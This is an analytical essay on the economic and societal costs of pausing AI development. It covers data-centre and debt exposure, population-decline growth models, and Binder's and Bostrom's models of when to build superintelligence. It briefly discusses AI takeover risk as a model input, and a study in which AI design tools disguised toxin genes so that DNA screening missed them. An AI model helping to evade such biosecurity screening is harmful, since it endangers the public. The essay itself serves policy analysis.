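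Electricians and pipefitters could probably find other jobs within months. Data-centre builders are so short of them that labour costs have risen by up to 30%, according to InfoCom's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα έργα data center απειλούν την ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026). The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that businesses in several parts of the country also can't find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Some workers would have to leave remote sites and look for jobs in towns, but most wouldn't need to learn a new trade.

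Equipment is less flexible, though memory makers could sell more to phone and computer companies, which have been competing with data centres for supplies. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* quotes an analyst who says that memory costs about five times as much as in early 2025 and storage about three times as much. Nvidia's best AI chips have fewer other uses, and half-built data centres would be hard to turn into housing.

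Stopping data centre construction would free little electricity at first, since unfinished data centres use hardly any. It would mainly reduce future demand. Power companies could send scarce gas turbines to other customers, though a power line built to a remote site can't be moved.

If AI development halted, investors could move their money in seconds, but it might not go anywhere useful. The National Memo describes a common view that AI spending accounts for most of the past year's rise of about one percentage point in ten-year government bond rates, though its writer isn't sure this is right. If it is, a halt would make borrowing cheaper for everyone else. That could revive housebuilding, which has shrunk in six of the last seven quarters because of high mortgage rates, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But lenders who had just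 lost money on data centres might not want to lend to housebuilders.

America's last housing crash shows what can go wrong. When housebuilding fell after 2006, builders should have been able to take other jobs, but people soon cut their spending on almost everything, and many builders stayed out of work for years. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had cut its interest rate almost to zero by the end of 2008, so it couldn't cut much further. It would have more room to cut rates now, though high inflation might make it reluctant.

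Yglesias is therefore probably right about the economy a few years after a halt. In the first year, the outcome would depend heavily on how quickly the Federal Reserve and the government supported spending elsewhere.

### The data-centre slowdown of 2026

A small slowdown has already happened. Cleanview, a company that tracks data centres with satellite images, found that developers began building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity in the United States between July and September 2026, 28% less than in the previous three months. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) US GDP still grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, the fastest in three years, according to Head Topics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026).

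This is weak evidence for Yglesias, because work continued on all the data centres already started. The slowdown may not last. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time in More Than a Year* (2026) reports that developers started another 4.6 gigawatts in October, the second-highest monthly total on record. Three buildings accounted for more than a third of that. If developers had started those three a month earlier, the third-quarter fall would have been about 14% instead of 28%.

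Cleanview's figures do show that a ban on new sites would take effect gradually. Developers had 58 gigawatts under construction in November, compared with 65 gigawatts in operation. They had started 38 gigawatts in the previous twelve months, so the unfinished sites equaled about a year and a half of starts at that rate. A government could let developers finish these sites while forbidding new ones, which would give workers time to find other jobs.

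Something like this may soon happen. In nine states, which have 41% of the country's planned capacity, the governor or governor-elect has promised or already imposed a pause. Most of these pledges affect only projects that haven't started, and developers might move those projects to other states. A national ban on new sites would be a much better test.

### From share prices to shops

Share prices can fall much faster than construction can slow. The seven largest American technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in about six weeks in autumn 2026, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Analysts blamed worries about spending, the success of politicians who oppose data centres, and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive.

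People who lose money on shares usually spend less, and a common rule of thumb puts the reduction at about three cents a year for each dollar lost. By that rule, a loss of $4 trillion would reduce spending by $120 billion a year, or 0.4% of GDP, and by somewhat less in the United States because foreigners own some of the shares. If a halt destroyed $15 trillion of wealth, spending would fall by $450 billion a year by the same rule, or about 1.5% of GDP.

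Consumer spending may be unusually sensitive to share prices now. Head Topics reports that richer households, whose wealth had grown with the stock market, led the rise in spending in the third quarter. According to The National Memo, total wages had grown by only 0.6% after inflation over the past year, too little to support such a large increase in spending.

A halt would hurt some technology companies more than others. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over after their investments in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later they spent $45.2 billion more than they took in. If a law stopped all of them from competing to build more advanced AI, they could keep their older businesses and spend far less on chips. Nvidia and companies that mainly rent out AI computing power would have much less other business to rely on.

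### From data centres to banks

Debt could turn a fall in share prices into a financial crisis. Suppose a developer borrows to build a data centre because an AI company has agreed to lease it. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026) reports that some leases let the customer cancel if the building is late. If a halt delays construction and the customer cancels, the developer has no rent to repay the loan with. The lender can seize the building and its chips and sell them, but other lenders may have to sell theirs at the same time, which would push prices down.

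Schroeder (2026) reports in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* that by October, the Federal Reserve had counted $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing in 2026, about five times the total for 2023. Together, existing debt, guarantees and leases that haven't begun could exceed $3 trillion. Large technology companies have promised much of this money without recording it as debt, so they could lose far more than their balance sheets suggest.

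Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion at risk in technology companies, data-centre developers, power companies and related businesses. Losing a tenth of this would cost them $100 billion, less than half of what American banks earned in 2024. But hedge funds that had borrowed heavily might have to sell other investments quickly, which could spread the losses to people who had never invested in AI.

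European banks look safer. By June they had promised €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. The European Central Bank considers the banks well placed to absorb a shock but is more worried about investment funds and other non-bank lenders, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

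### A recession, a depression or a collapse?

The IMF's October 2026 scenario combines several of these effects. Disappointment with AI's profits or productivity causes a sharp fall in investment and share prices. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) reports that this would reduce world output by 1.1% by 2028 and American output by 1.8%. The IMF thinks a global recession is unlikely to result. It forecasts American growth of 2.3% in 2027, so even if the entire 1.8% loss came that year, the economy would still grow by about 0.5%.

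To compare this with past crises, we need to include the growth lost during them. The next table assumes that output would otherwise have grown by 2.5% a year.

| | Fall in American output | Shortfall compared with normal growth |
|---|---|---|
| IMF's AI scenario | None, if growth is otherwise as forecast | 1.8% |
| 2007–2009 | About 4% | About 7.5% |
| Great Depression, 1929–1933 | About 26% | About 33% |

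The IMF was describing a market correction, and a halt could do less damage than that or more. Companies could keep earning money from existing AI, and a government could announce its plans early and help lenders. But a sudden ban would also stop companies that still wanted to invest, and it might come during a war or an oil crisis, when the economy was already weak. Even if a halt did three times as much damage as the IMF's scenario, the shortfall would be 5.4%, still smaller than in 2007–2009. A halt would have to do about eighteen times as much damage as that scenario to match the Depression.

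None of these estimates comes close to a collapse, and even the Depression wasn't one. A quarter of American workers were unemployed at its worst, but the country kept its factories and institutions, and by 1936 output was higher than in 1929.

The Depression helped Hitler take power in Germany, so a severe enough slump could lead to dictatorship or war. For a halt to AI to do this, the damage would have to be much larger than the IMF expects. Hidden debts are the most plausible way that could happen, as in 2008, when few people knew which banks would lose money until the crisis had begun.

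The AI boom may end even without a halt. *From AI boom to economic bust*, in The Korea Times, argues that the bubble will certainly burst and might cause a recession. If that is right, a halt would change when the crash happened and perhaps make it smaller, because companies would have borrowed less by then.

### Freezing AI or switching it off

All these costs assume that people can keep using existing AI. A freeze on development might make more computing power available to them. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, argues in the Indian newspaper Mint that if a pause on new data centres made computing scarce, investors would devote less of it to developing models and more to selling access to existing ones. A ban on training would push companies to do the same. The Business Times reports that Microsoft's cloud computing division, which rents out computers for AI and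 much else, had sales of $33.2 billion in the third quarter. Most of that business could continue under a freeze.

Switching off existing systems would be a different kind of shock. A company that had dismissed half its customer-service staff would have to hire them back or leave calls unanswered, and programmers would have to write and check much more code themselves. The damage would depend on how many firms relied on AI for essential work and how quickly they could go back to working without it. When the United States suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, customers could switch to other models, which would be impossible if governments shut them all down.

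Rajan says that most businesses are adopting AI slowly and that the AI capabilities available to them are still modest, which means many could probably still manage without it. That will become harder as they redesign jobs around AI and experienced staff leave. A government that thinks it might have to switch off a dangerous system could require hospitals, banks and power companies to practise working without it.

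## Would society decline or collapse without advanced AI?

Halting AI development might do little harm in the first ten years and still leave people much worse off a century later. Some people believe that engineered pandemics, falling birth rates or government debt will ruin society unless advanced AI arrives in time to help. A shrinking population could well stop economic growth, but society would collapse only if something else went wrong too. Most of these dangers have remedies other than advanced AI, and advanced AI could make several of the dangers worse.

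### "Careening towards Venezuela"

In 2023 Scott Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. If people never built it, he thought there was a better than even chance that within a century they would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela".

Alexander expected that humanity would most likely kill itself with synthetic biology, for example by releasing a virus designed to be deadly. If that didn't happen, he thought stagnation, increasingly authoritarian politics and falling birth rates would make the world poorer and its institutions worse. These problems would take a few generations to become critical, and he didn't worry about them much because he expected some new technology to change everything first. The only candidates he knew of were AI and human genetic enhancement, and he thought genetic enhancement would be even easier to ban than AI.

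His forecast combines very different outcomes. Venezuela's economy shrank by about three quarters between 2013 and 2021, and more than seven million people left. A lasting worldwide decline on that scale would be close to a collapse. But a country can careen towards Venezuela for a long time without getting there, so the 50% isn't a forecast of collapse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 9%, and the median domain expert put it at 20%. Those figures include catastrophes caused by AI but leave out gradual decline.

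Alexander linked to six pieces of writing as evidence of decline, and one commenter went through them all. The first was about progress slowing down, which would still leave people better off each year. The second was about cost disease, the tendency of services such as teaching to get more expensive as other industries become more productive. It has accompanied two centuries of rapid growth, and another commenter added that growth causes it. The third argued that some definitions of democracy would permit totalitarian government, but not that such government was becoming more likely. The fourth was about American liberals who try to silence dissent, but the Soviet Union and China both had long periods of growth while tolerating much less dissent. The fifth was about whether governments would choose better policies if they had to compete with each other. In the sixth, Alexander himself argued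 that world population would still be growing slightly in 2100 and that any genetic decline in intelligence would be very small.

The commenter was right that none of this shows progress reversing, but did not address synthetic biology, which Alexander considered the most likely cause of disaster.

Matthew Barnett thought a worldwide slide into poverty and mob rule was about as far-fetched as a worldwide ban on AI, so it made little sense to take one seriously and dismiss the other. Alexander answered that governments often stop things just by making them annoying to do, as California has done with new housing. Regulation might slow down chips and research so much that civilization lost the ability to advance before anyone could train a dangerous AI on a laptop. Society's decline would then make a temporary halt permanent. He thought this was more likely than a global police state.

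Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, gives newer numbers, which he calls fake. He puts the chance that people destroy themselves during a thirty-year pause at 5% with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 14%. At the same yearly risk, that chance would reach about 40% over a century, not far below his earlier figure, but the chance from social decline alone would be only about 16%.

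Some of that risk would exist without a pause, since a nuclear war could also happen during a race to build superintelligence. Alexander lists both nuclear war and a bioweapon among the things that could go wrong on the way there. He also thinks a pause might make dictatorship less likely, although in 2023 authoritarian politics was one of his reasons for fearing a future without AI.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

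Falling birth rates are a stronger argument for stagnation. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself, and rich countries averaged about 1.7 by the late 2010s. In 2024 the United Nations projected that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Nobody knows whether it would then level off or keep falling.

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) works out what would happen if the population fell forever. Jones, a Stanford economist, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that economists had typically assumed a growing or at least stable population. Population matters because everyone can use the same idea at once. If one person invents a better battery, billions of people can have one, so each person's income depends partly on how many other people are having ideas.

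In the simplest version of Jones's model, income per person is proportional to the stock of knowledge, A. The population, N, shrinks at a constant rate, η. Knowledge grows at the rate

αN^λ / A^β

where α measures how good people are at finding ideas. If λ is 1, twice as many people find ideas twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Studies of several industries suggest that β is about 3, which means that every time knowledge doubles, it takes eight times as many people to keep it growing at the same rate. Computer chips are a good example. By the 2010s, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

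Let A₀ be today's knowledge and g₀ its present growth rate. Multiplying the growth rate by A^β and adding up the result over *t* years gives

A = A₀ × [1 + (βg₀ / λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

As *t* increases, e^(−ληt) shrinks towards zero, so knowledge approaches a ceiling of

A₀ × [1 + βg₀ / (λη)]^(1/β)

Suppose knowledge now grows by 1% a year and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, roughly what happens if women have 1.8 children each. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the ceiling is

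(1 + 3 × 1% / 0.5%)^(1/3) = 7^(1/3) ≈ 1.9

times today's level. Jones's own example has the population shrinking by 1% a year, and income per person then levels off at 60% to 90% above today's.

If the population keeps shrinking, there is a limit to how rich people can get, because only so many people will ever live. At a decline of 0.5% a year, the total number of years people will live from now on is 200 times today's population. That leaves time for a lot of thinking, but a finite amount, and each new idea takes more of it than the last. If the population stopped shrinking at any level above zero, people would keep getting richer without limit, though more and more slowly.

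The next table follows the 0.5% example through time.

| Years from now | Population | Income per person | Yearly growth in income per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| 50 | 78% | 133% | 0.33% | 103% |
| 100 | 61% | 150% | 0.18% | 91% |
| 200 | 37% | 169% | 0.08% | 62% |
| 500 | 8% | 187% | 0.01% | 15% |

Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book on population decline. In the table, average income never falls and ends up almost twice as high as today, while the population keeps shrinking.

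He also found that governments could wait too long to fix the problem. Part of the value of an extra child to society is that she may have ideas everyone can use. Once a small population has a huge stock of knowledge, her ideas add little to it, and the best policy no longer makes the population grow. In his main example, this point comes when productivity growth drops below about 0.1% a year. In the table, growth takes about 165 years to fall that far.

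The ceiling is very uncertain. If ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), the ceiling in the 0.5% example is 7.4 times today's income instead of 1.9 times. The model also treats everyone as a researcher. Very few people do research now, and their share of the population could rise for decades as more people in India and Africa go to university. Jones says his results are not a forecast and notes that longer lives, high-fertility groups or AI could each prevent this outcome.

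Some people would welcome a smaller population. *Actually, the problem in the world is that there are too many rich people* contrasts Jones's result with the degrowth view that small families and shrinking economies are a necessary adaptation to the planet's limits. Someone with that view could accept every number in the table but deny that they amount to a decline.

### From stagnation to collapse

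Getting from the Empty Planet to a collapse requires a further premise, such as that people forget things. Jones says that if knowledge were lost at a constant rate, living standards in his model would fall instead of levelling off. If people lost 0.1% of their useful knowledge every year, income per person in the 0.5% example would peak at about 1.5 times today's level after some 220 years, then take more than six centuries to fall back to where it is now.

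That is a very slow collapse, and people may not lose knowledge even that fast. The economist Michael Kremer, whom Jones cites, noted that technology declined in Tasmania over thousands of years, and that the population of nearby Flinders Island died out. He thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole. Both populations were tiny and had no writing.

A large drop in population could also make some industries impossible. Nobody knows how many people it takes to support an advanced chip industry, but if it takes three billion, today's population would fall below that after about 200 years of shrinking at 0.5% a year. Losing the chip industry could count as a collapse.

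Politics might also fail first, because when the economy isn't growing, one group can gain only at another's expense. But incomes barely grew for most of history, and many societies still lasted for centuries, though most were violent and few were free.

Better tools for researchers would raise α, the rate at which people find ideas, and so raise the ceiling on income. In the 0.5% example, doubling α would lift the ceiling from 1.9 to about 2.4 times today's income, and increasing it tenfold would lift the ceiling to 3.9 times. Existing AI might provide some of this improvement, even during a halt. But no fixed improvement in tools would remove the ceiling, because the number of people using them keeps falling. Keeping growth going would take researchers whose numbers don't shrink, which could mean AI that does research by itself.

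It could also mean more children. Nobody knows how to raise birth rates reliably, and South Korea has spent more than $200 billion trying while its birth rate fell to the lowest of any country. But Israel is rich and its women average almost three children, so wealth doesn't make small families inevitable. Advanced AI might not help birth rates either. Alexander imagines several ways an AI-made paradise could go wrong, including endless addictive video and robot lovers.

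### Robin Hanson's darker view

The economist Robin Hanson expects falling birth rates to do more damage than Jones's model implies. He argues that innovation depends on the size of the economy, since a company is more willing to pay to develop a new product if it can sell it to many customers. He expects innovation to nearly stop as economies shrink. He also thinks modern culture is drifting towards habits that don't sustain it, including small families, and that insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, will eventually replace it. He compares this to the rise of Christianity in the Roman Empire.

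Jones mentions that high-fertility groups might rescue economic growth. Hanson thinks they would end the shortage of people but probably not the shortage of new ideas, because the groups he has in mind often distrust modern technology and education. There are about 400,000 Amish, and their numbers double roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would reach eight billion in under 300 years.

That is a calculation rather than a prediction, and it shows how much Hanson's view depends on cultures staying the same. Catholic families in Quebec were large for generations, but the province's birth rate fell from almost four children per woman in 1960 to about two in 1970. A group might also become more interested in science as it grew and had to run hospitals and power stations.

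If Hanson is right, modern civilization would lose its dominance and many of its institutions, but people would survive and might one day industrialize again. He doesn't fear advanced AI, which he regards as humanity's descendants. In 2026 he argued against a pause, partly because attempts to limit big changes have typically blocked them indefinitely. His main example was nuclear power. When a reader listed the hundreds of reactors now in use, he replied that nuclear power's potential had been vastly larger. Another reader argued that a country that rejects nuclear power can see what it is missing by looking abroad, but if the whole world paused AI, no country would be left to show what everyone was missing.

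### Engineered pandemics

An engineered pandemic could kill a large part of humanity within a few years, long before a falling birth rate made anyone poorer. This risk is therefore the best reason to think the world might need advanced AI soon.

AI could help by designing vaccines, but it would have saved very little time on the covid vaccines unless it also sped up testing and manufacturing. Moderna and its partners in the US government settled on a design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Testing and manufacturing took most of the next eleven months.

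Several useful defences don't need advanced AI. People who want to build a virus from scratch usually have to order its genetic material from a DNA company, which can check orders for dangerous sequences. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that the United States had a national policy on such screening by late November 2026. Governments can also look for new viruses in sewage, stockpile good masks and clean the air in public buildings. Screening is the easiest of these to evade, since a customer could order from a country with weaker rules or buy a machine that makes DNA.

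AI can also make the danger worse. Many biologists are trying to use it to design proteins and viruses almost from scratch, for medicines and other good purposes. In 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported that AI design tools could disguise the genes of known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They helped fix the software, which then caught most but not all of the disguised genes. Alexander expects AI companies to work hard to stop their models from helping with bioweapons, and governments to ban freely available models after the first big scare.

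A halt would stop developers from giving attackers better tools, but it would do nothing about existing models that can help them. It would make people safer only if the next few generations of AI would have helped attackers more than defenders. Attackers have one advantage here, because a vaccine has to go through clinical trials and a designed virus doesn't.

### Public debt

Elon Musk, whose companies develop both AI and robots, said in early 2026 that the United States was certain to go bankrupt without them and that nothing else could solve its debt problem. Faster growth would certainly help. Let *d* be the government's debt as a share of GDP, *r* the interest rate it pays, *g* the growth rate of GDP, and *p* the amount it borrows each year before paying interest, also as a share of GDP. The debt ratio then rises each year by about

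*p* + (*r* − *g*) × *d*

The US federal government owes investors about 100% of GDP. If it pays 3.5% interest, borrows 2.5% of GDP before interest, and GDP grows by 4% a year without adjusting for inflation, all of which are close to recent figures, the ratio rises by

2.5% + (3.5% − 4%) × 100% = 2 percentage points a year.

If AI raised growth from 4% to 6% and interest rates didn't change, the ratio would stop rising. But the government could get the same result with tax rises or spending cuts worth 2% of GDP, or about $620 billion a year. That would be very unpopular but possible, since Americans pay about a quarter of GDP in taxes, while people in the average rich country pay about a third. So Musk is wrong that nothing else would work, though he may be right that politicians won't try it.

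"Bankruptcy" is also a misleading word for what would happen if they didn't. The United States borrows in dollars, which it can create, so high inflation is more likely than a default. Argentina has been through both several times, with great hardship, but still has its industry and institutions. Britain owed more than 200% of GDP after the Second World War and gradually reduced its debt without defaulting. A debt crisis could disrupt a society for years, but would rarely cause a collapse.

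Debt gets harder to manage when the population shrinks. In the Empty Planet example, total output starts to fall after about 27 years, although the average person is still getting richer. The government must then pay interest on its old debts from a smaller economy while paying pensions to a larger share of the population. Japan has faced a mild version of this. Its population has been falling since about 2010 and its government owes more than 200% of GDP, yet the country remains rich and orderly.

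AI may currently be making America's debt more expensive. If AI investment caused most of the past year's one-percentage-point rise in long-term interest rates, the government will eventually pay about $310 billion more a year in interest on a debt of this size. Advanced AI could also reduce tax revenue, because most federal revenue comes from taxes on individuals, mainly on their earnings. If machines did most of the work, the government would have to tax their owners much more heavily, and by then the owners might be powerful enough to prevent that.

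### The best chance to jump?

In an essay published on 30 November 2026, wolajacy warned that "if no one builds it, everyone dies" and used the fear of decline to argue against pausing now. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction, and that people may never have a better chance to build it.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that everyone alive today will die without advanced AI, because it is the only plausible way to prevent their deaths. This may give individuals a reason to want AI soon, but it doesn't concern the decline of society, which has always continued as its members died.

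wolajacy expects a pause to bring on an AI winter because progress looks exponential only while investors keep putting in more money. Without them, the one remaining force driving AI forward would be Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. As evidence that investors scare easily, the essay mentions the recent crisis over Jensen Huang's departure as head of Nvidia.

The Huang crisis doesn't quite support this conclusion. Zvi reports that the market dropped so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Huang. Investors did panic, but a government that wanted the boom to continue acted quickly to reassure them. It might not reassure them after agreeing to a pause, but it could when the pause ended.

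An AI winter would also have to be very long to mean that advanced AI is never built. Suppose developers need 1,000 times as much computing power as they can afford when the money runs out, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. They could afford it after 25 years even if investment never grew again. If better methods also reduced the computation needed by a third each year, about half the recent rate of improvement, it would take about ten years. Investors abandoned AI in the 1970s and in the late 1980s, and returned both times.

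Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, had already rejected the choice between now and never. He and his co-author would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They think the choice is between rushing ahead, which would kill everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly. Holly Elmore, who has led protests in favour of a pause, objected that Alexander's 2023 forecast left out the possibility that people might never learn to make AI safe, in which case it couldn't rescue a declining civilization.

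The essay's argument is stronger if Jones is right about population. wolajacy points out that Moore's law depends on the general progress of civilization, and in the Empty Planet example that progress runs out. All future growth in knowledge there equals about 65 years of growth at today's pace. If advanced AI needs more progress than that, people will never build it, and civilization will get stuck behind Harris's first door even without a disaster. But a thirty-year pause would come early, before most of the decline in population. Alexander thinks that even a good pause could gain only 20 to 50 years, and after 50 years the people in the table are a third richer than today.

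Sudden disasters are a better reason to worry about waiting forever. On Alexander's 2026 figures, bioweapons and nuclear weapons together have about a 10% chance of destroying humanity within thirty years. If that risk stayed constant, it would reach about 82% over five centuries, but less than 2% over five years. So the slogan is much more persuasive against a permanent ban than against a short pause. Even against a permanent ban, it depends on people finding no other way to reduce the risk for five hundred years, and they have already cut the world's nuclear stockpile by more than 80% from its peak without advanced AI.

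## How do people with the same premises reach opposite conclusions?

Two people can agree that advanced AI is feasible and has a 20% chance of killing everyone, yet one may want to build it now and the other may want to wait decades. They might disagree about how dangerous waiting would be, how much safer AI would become in the meantime, or whose lives count.

### A model of waiting

Suppose people could build advanced AI today, with a probability p₀ that it would destroy humanity. If it didn't, it would protect people from all other dangers. If they built it, humanity would survive with probability 1 − p₀.

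Alternatively, people could wait *t* years. They would first have to survive the wait, with a background risk of *s* every year, and then survive AI, whose risk by then would be pₜ. The chance of surviving both is

(1 − s)^t × (1 − pₜ)

and waiting is the better choice if this is greater than 1 − p₀.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, explains how Bostrom distinguished the two dangers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A "state risk" comes from staying in a vulnerable condition, so it accumulates the longer people stay there. A "step risk", which the philosopher Toby Ord calls a transition risk, comes from the act of leaving, and people face it once whether they leave early or late. A climber on a ledge under falling rocks faces a state risk every minute and a transition risk when she jumps to safety. Resting for a while might make the jump safer, but she shouldn't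 rest for long because the rocks keep falling.

Scott Alexander's estimates from 2023 suggest a first case, in which p₀ is 20% and the background risk is 50% per century, or about 0.7% a year. (This is harsher than he intended, because his 50% included severe decline as well as extinction.) Humanity has a 0.5^0.1 = 93.3% chance of surviving a ten-year wait, so waiting ten years pays only if

0.933 × (1 − pₜ) > 0.8

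which means that AI risk must fall below about 14%. Even if AI became perfectly safe, a wait of more than about 32 years wouldn't pay, because the chance of surviving that long is already down to 80%.

The next table compares this case with two others, one where AI is far more dangerous and one where the world without AI is far safer.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI risk now (p₀)** | 20% | 90% | 20% |
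| **Background risk per century** | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| **A ten-year wait pays if AI risk falls below** | 14% | 89% | just under 20% |
| **Longest wait that could pay, if AI became perfectly safe** | 32 years | 332 years | 435 years |
| **Best wait, if AI risk falls by 10% a year** | 11 years | 25 years | 35 years |

Someone who believes Case B or C could support a halt lasting centuries if making AI safe took that long. But the best wait is much shorter than the longest worthwhile one. In all three cases, it is between one and four decades if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year.

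### How quickly does AI get safer?

The last row of the table comes from Binder's main result. If AI risk falls at a steady rate *r*, waiting one more year removes about *r* × *p* of it, where *p* is the current AI risk. But the extra year also adds a background risk of *s*, which matters only in the futures where AI would have gone well, so it costs about *s* × (1 − *p*). People should wait as long as the gain is greater than the cost, and build AI when its risk has fallen to

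p = s / (s + r)

With safety progress of 10% a year and a background risk of 0.1% a year, this threshold is about 1%. Binder was surprised that a risk of a few per cent could so easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

In Case A the threshold is about 6%, and AI risk would fall to that level after 11 years. If AI risk fell by only 2% a year, the threshold would be about 25%. The present risk of 20% is already below that, so people should build immediately. Waiting and building now break even when the risk falls by about 2.7% a year. Two people could therefore agree on the dangers of AI and of waiting, and still reach opposite conclusions because one expects safety research to go five times as fast.

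Binder adds that a government may accept more danger than humanity should, because it cares about its own survival. If it sees a 1% yearly chance that a nuclear war will destroy it, it will accept an AI risk of up to about 9% instead of 1%. Publishing a new safety technique could then backfire. For example, it could reduce AI risk from 12% to 5%, which is low enough for the government to go ahead but still too high for humanity. This is a real worry if the government would otherwise have held off for a long time, but the technique still helps if the government would soon have built the AI anyway once the risk fell to 9%.

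### What the model leaves out

One assumption in the model is that successful AI would end the background risk. If AI did nothing about nuclear war or engineered pandemics, people would face those dangers whether or not they had built it. Waiting would then not lower their chance of survival, and would raise it whenever it made AI even slightly safer. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on how much of the background risk AI could remove.

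The model also counts every background disaster as permanent, although survivors of a collapse would probably rebuild. If only a tenth of the background risk in Case A were permanent, the longest wait that could be worthwhile would be 322 years instead of 32.

A halt might itself add to the danger. Suppose imposing one brings a 5% chance of a catastrophic war. In Case A, a ten-year wait would then have to cut AI risk below about 10%, rather than 14%. But a halt could also make the wait safer, since some of the background risk comes from people who might use better AI to design a virus.

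Waiting might not make AI safer, because researchers may need more capable systems to study, or because cheaper chips may let careless groups build what only a few companies can build now. If the risk from AI stays at 20% or rises during the wait, a delay of any length isn't worthwhile.

A bad outcome from AI might also fall short of extinction. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 50%. If AI would leave people alive and reasonably well off in half of those takeovers, p₀ would be 25%, and with Case A's background risk the longest wait that could be worthwhile would fall from 100 years to about 42. Whether life under an AI government counts as surviving is a value judgment outside the model's scope.

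### If only people now alive count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only what would be best for people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. For these people, the main state risk is ageing and disease, which Bostrom notes cause most of the world's 170,000 deaths a day. He therefore thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette, the common comparison.

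He starts with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Building it then increases life expectancy if

(1 − p₀) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever the risk is below 97%. This is not a recommendation to accept a 97% risk, since waiting might be better than either choice. The figure also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended lives by only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

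Bostrom then asks when to build advanced AI. In his model, an average of 40 remaining years of life means a constant death rate of 2.5% (1 in 40) a year, more than three times the background risk in Case A. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to build is when that risk reaches about 19%, compared with 6% in Case A and 0.5% in Case C. Starting from a risk of 20%, people should wait about eight months, instead of 11 years in Case A or 35 in Case C. All three calculations use the same facts about AI, and the only change is from considering the survival of humanity to considering the survival of people alive today.

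In Bostrom's model, waiting is sometimes better than building immediately. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is more than nine years. The best wait can also depend on how much people care about the distant future. If the risk starts at 50% but falls by only 1% a year, people who value every year of life equally should build immediately, while those who value each year 3% less than the one before should wait 29 years, because the centuries they stand to gain are worth less to them.

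In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest just after developers have a complete system to test. His slogan is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and then pause before fully deploying it. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and its risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best pause at that point is about nine months. A treaty like MIRI's would stop developers long before they reached AGI.

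Bostrom says his models don't support any particular policy on their own. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including several of the political dangers of enforcing one.

### Objections to Bostrom

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a count of life-years leaves out things ordinary people want, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later date but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He claimed only that the person-affecting view might be one part of a sensible view, not that it was correct.

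Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the choice of ethical view had settled the answer in advance. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. Another participant cited a survey in which people asked directly didn't regard human extinction as uniquely bad. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

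One commenter changed Bostrom's model slightly by assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to 11 years. People could still expect to live another 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 if they considered only themselves, and AI risk at launch would fall from nearly 19% to about 6%. This seems to me the most damaging objection because it accepts nearly all of Bostrom's assumptions, and most people probably care about future generations at least that much.

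Others in the discussion raised possibilities that Bostrom's main calculations leave out. Medicine might greatly extend lives without superintelligence, so people could wait much longer for it. Bostrom agreed and included versions with much lower death rates, but he didn't estimate how likely such advances are. AI could also produce something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls it. Including that possibility would favour waiting if waiting made it less likely.

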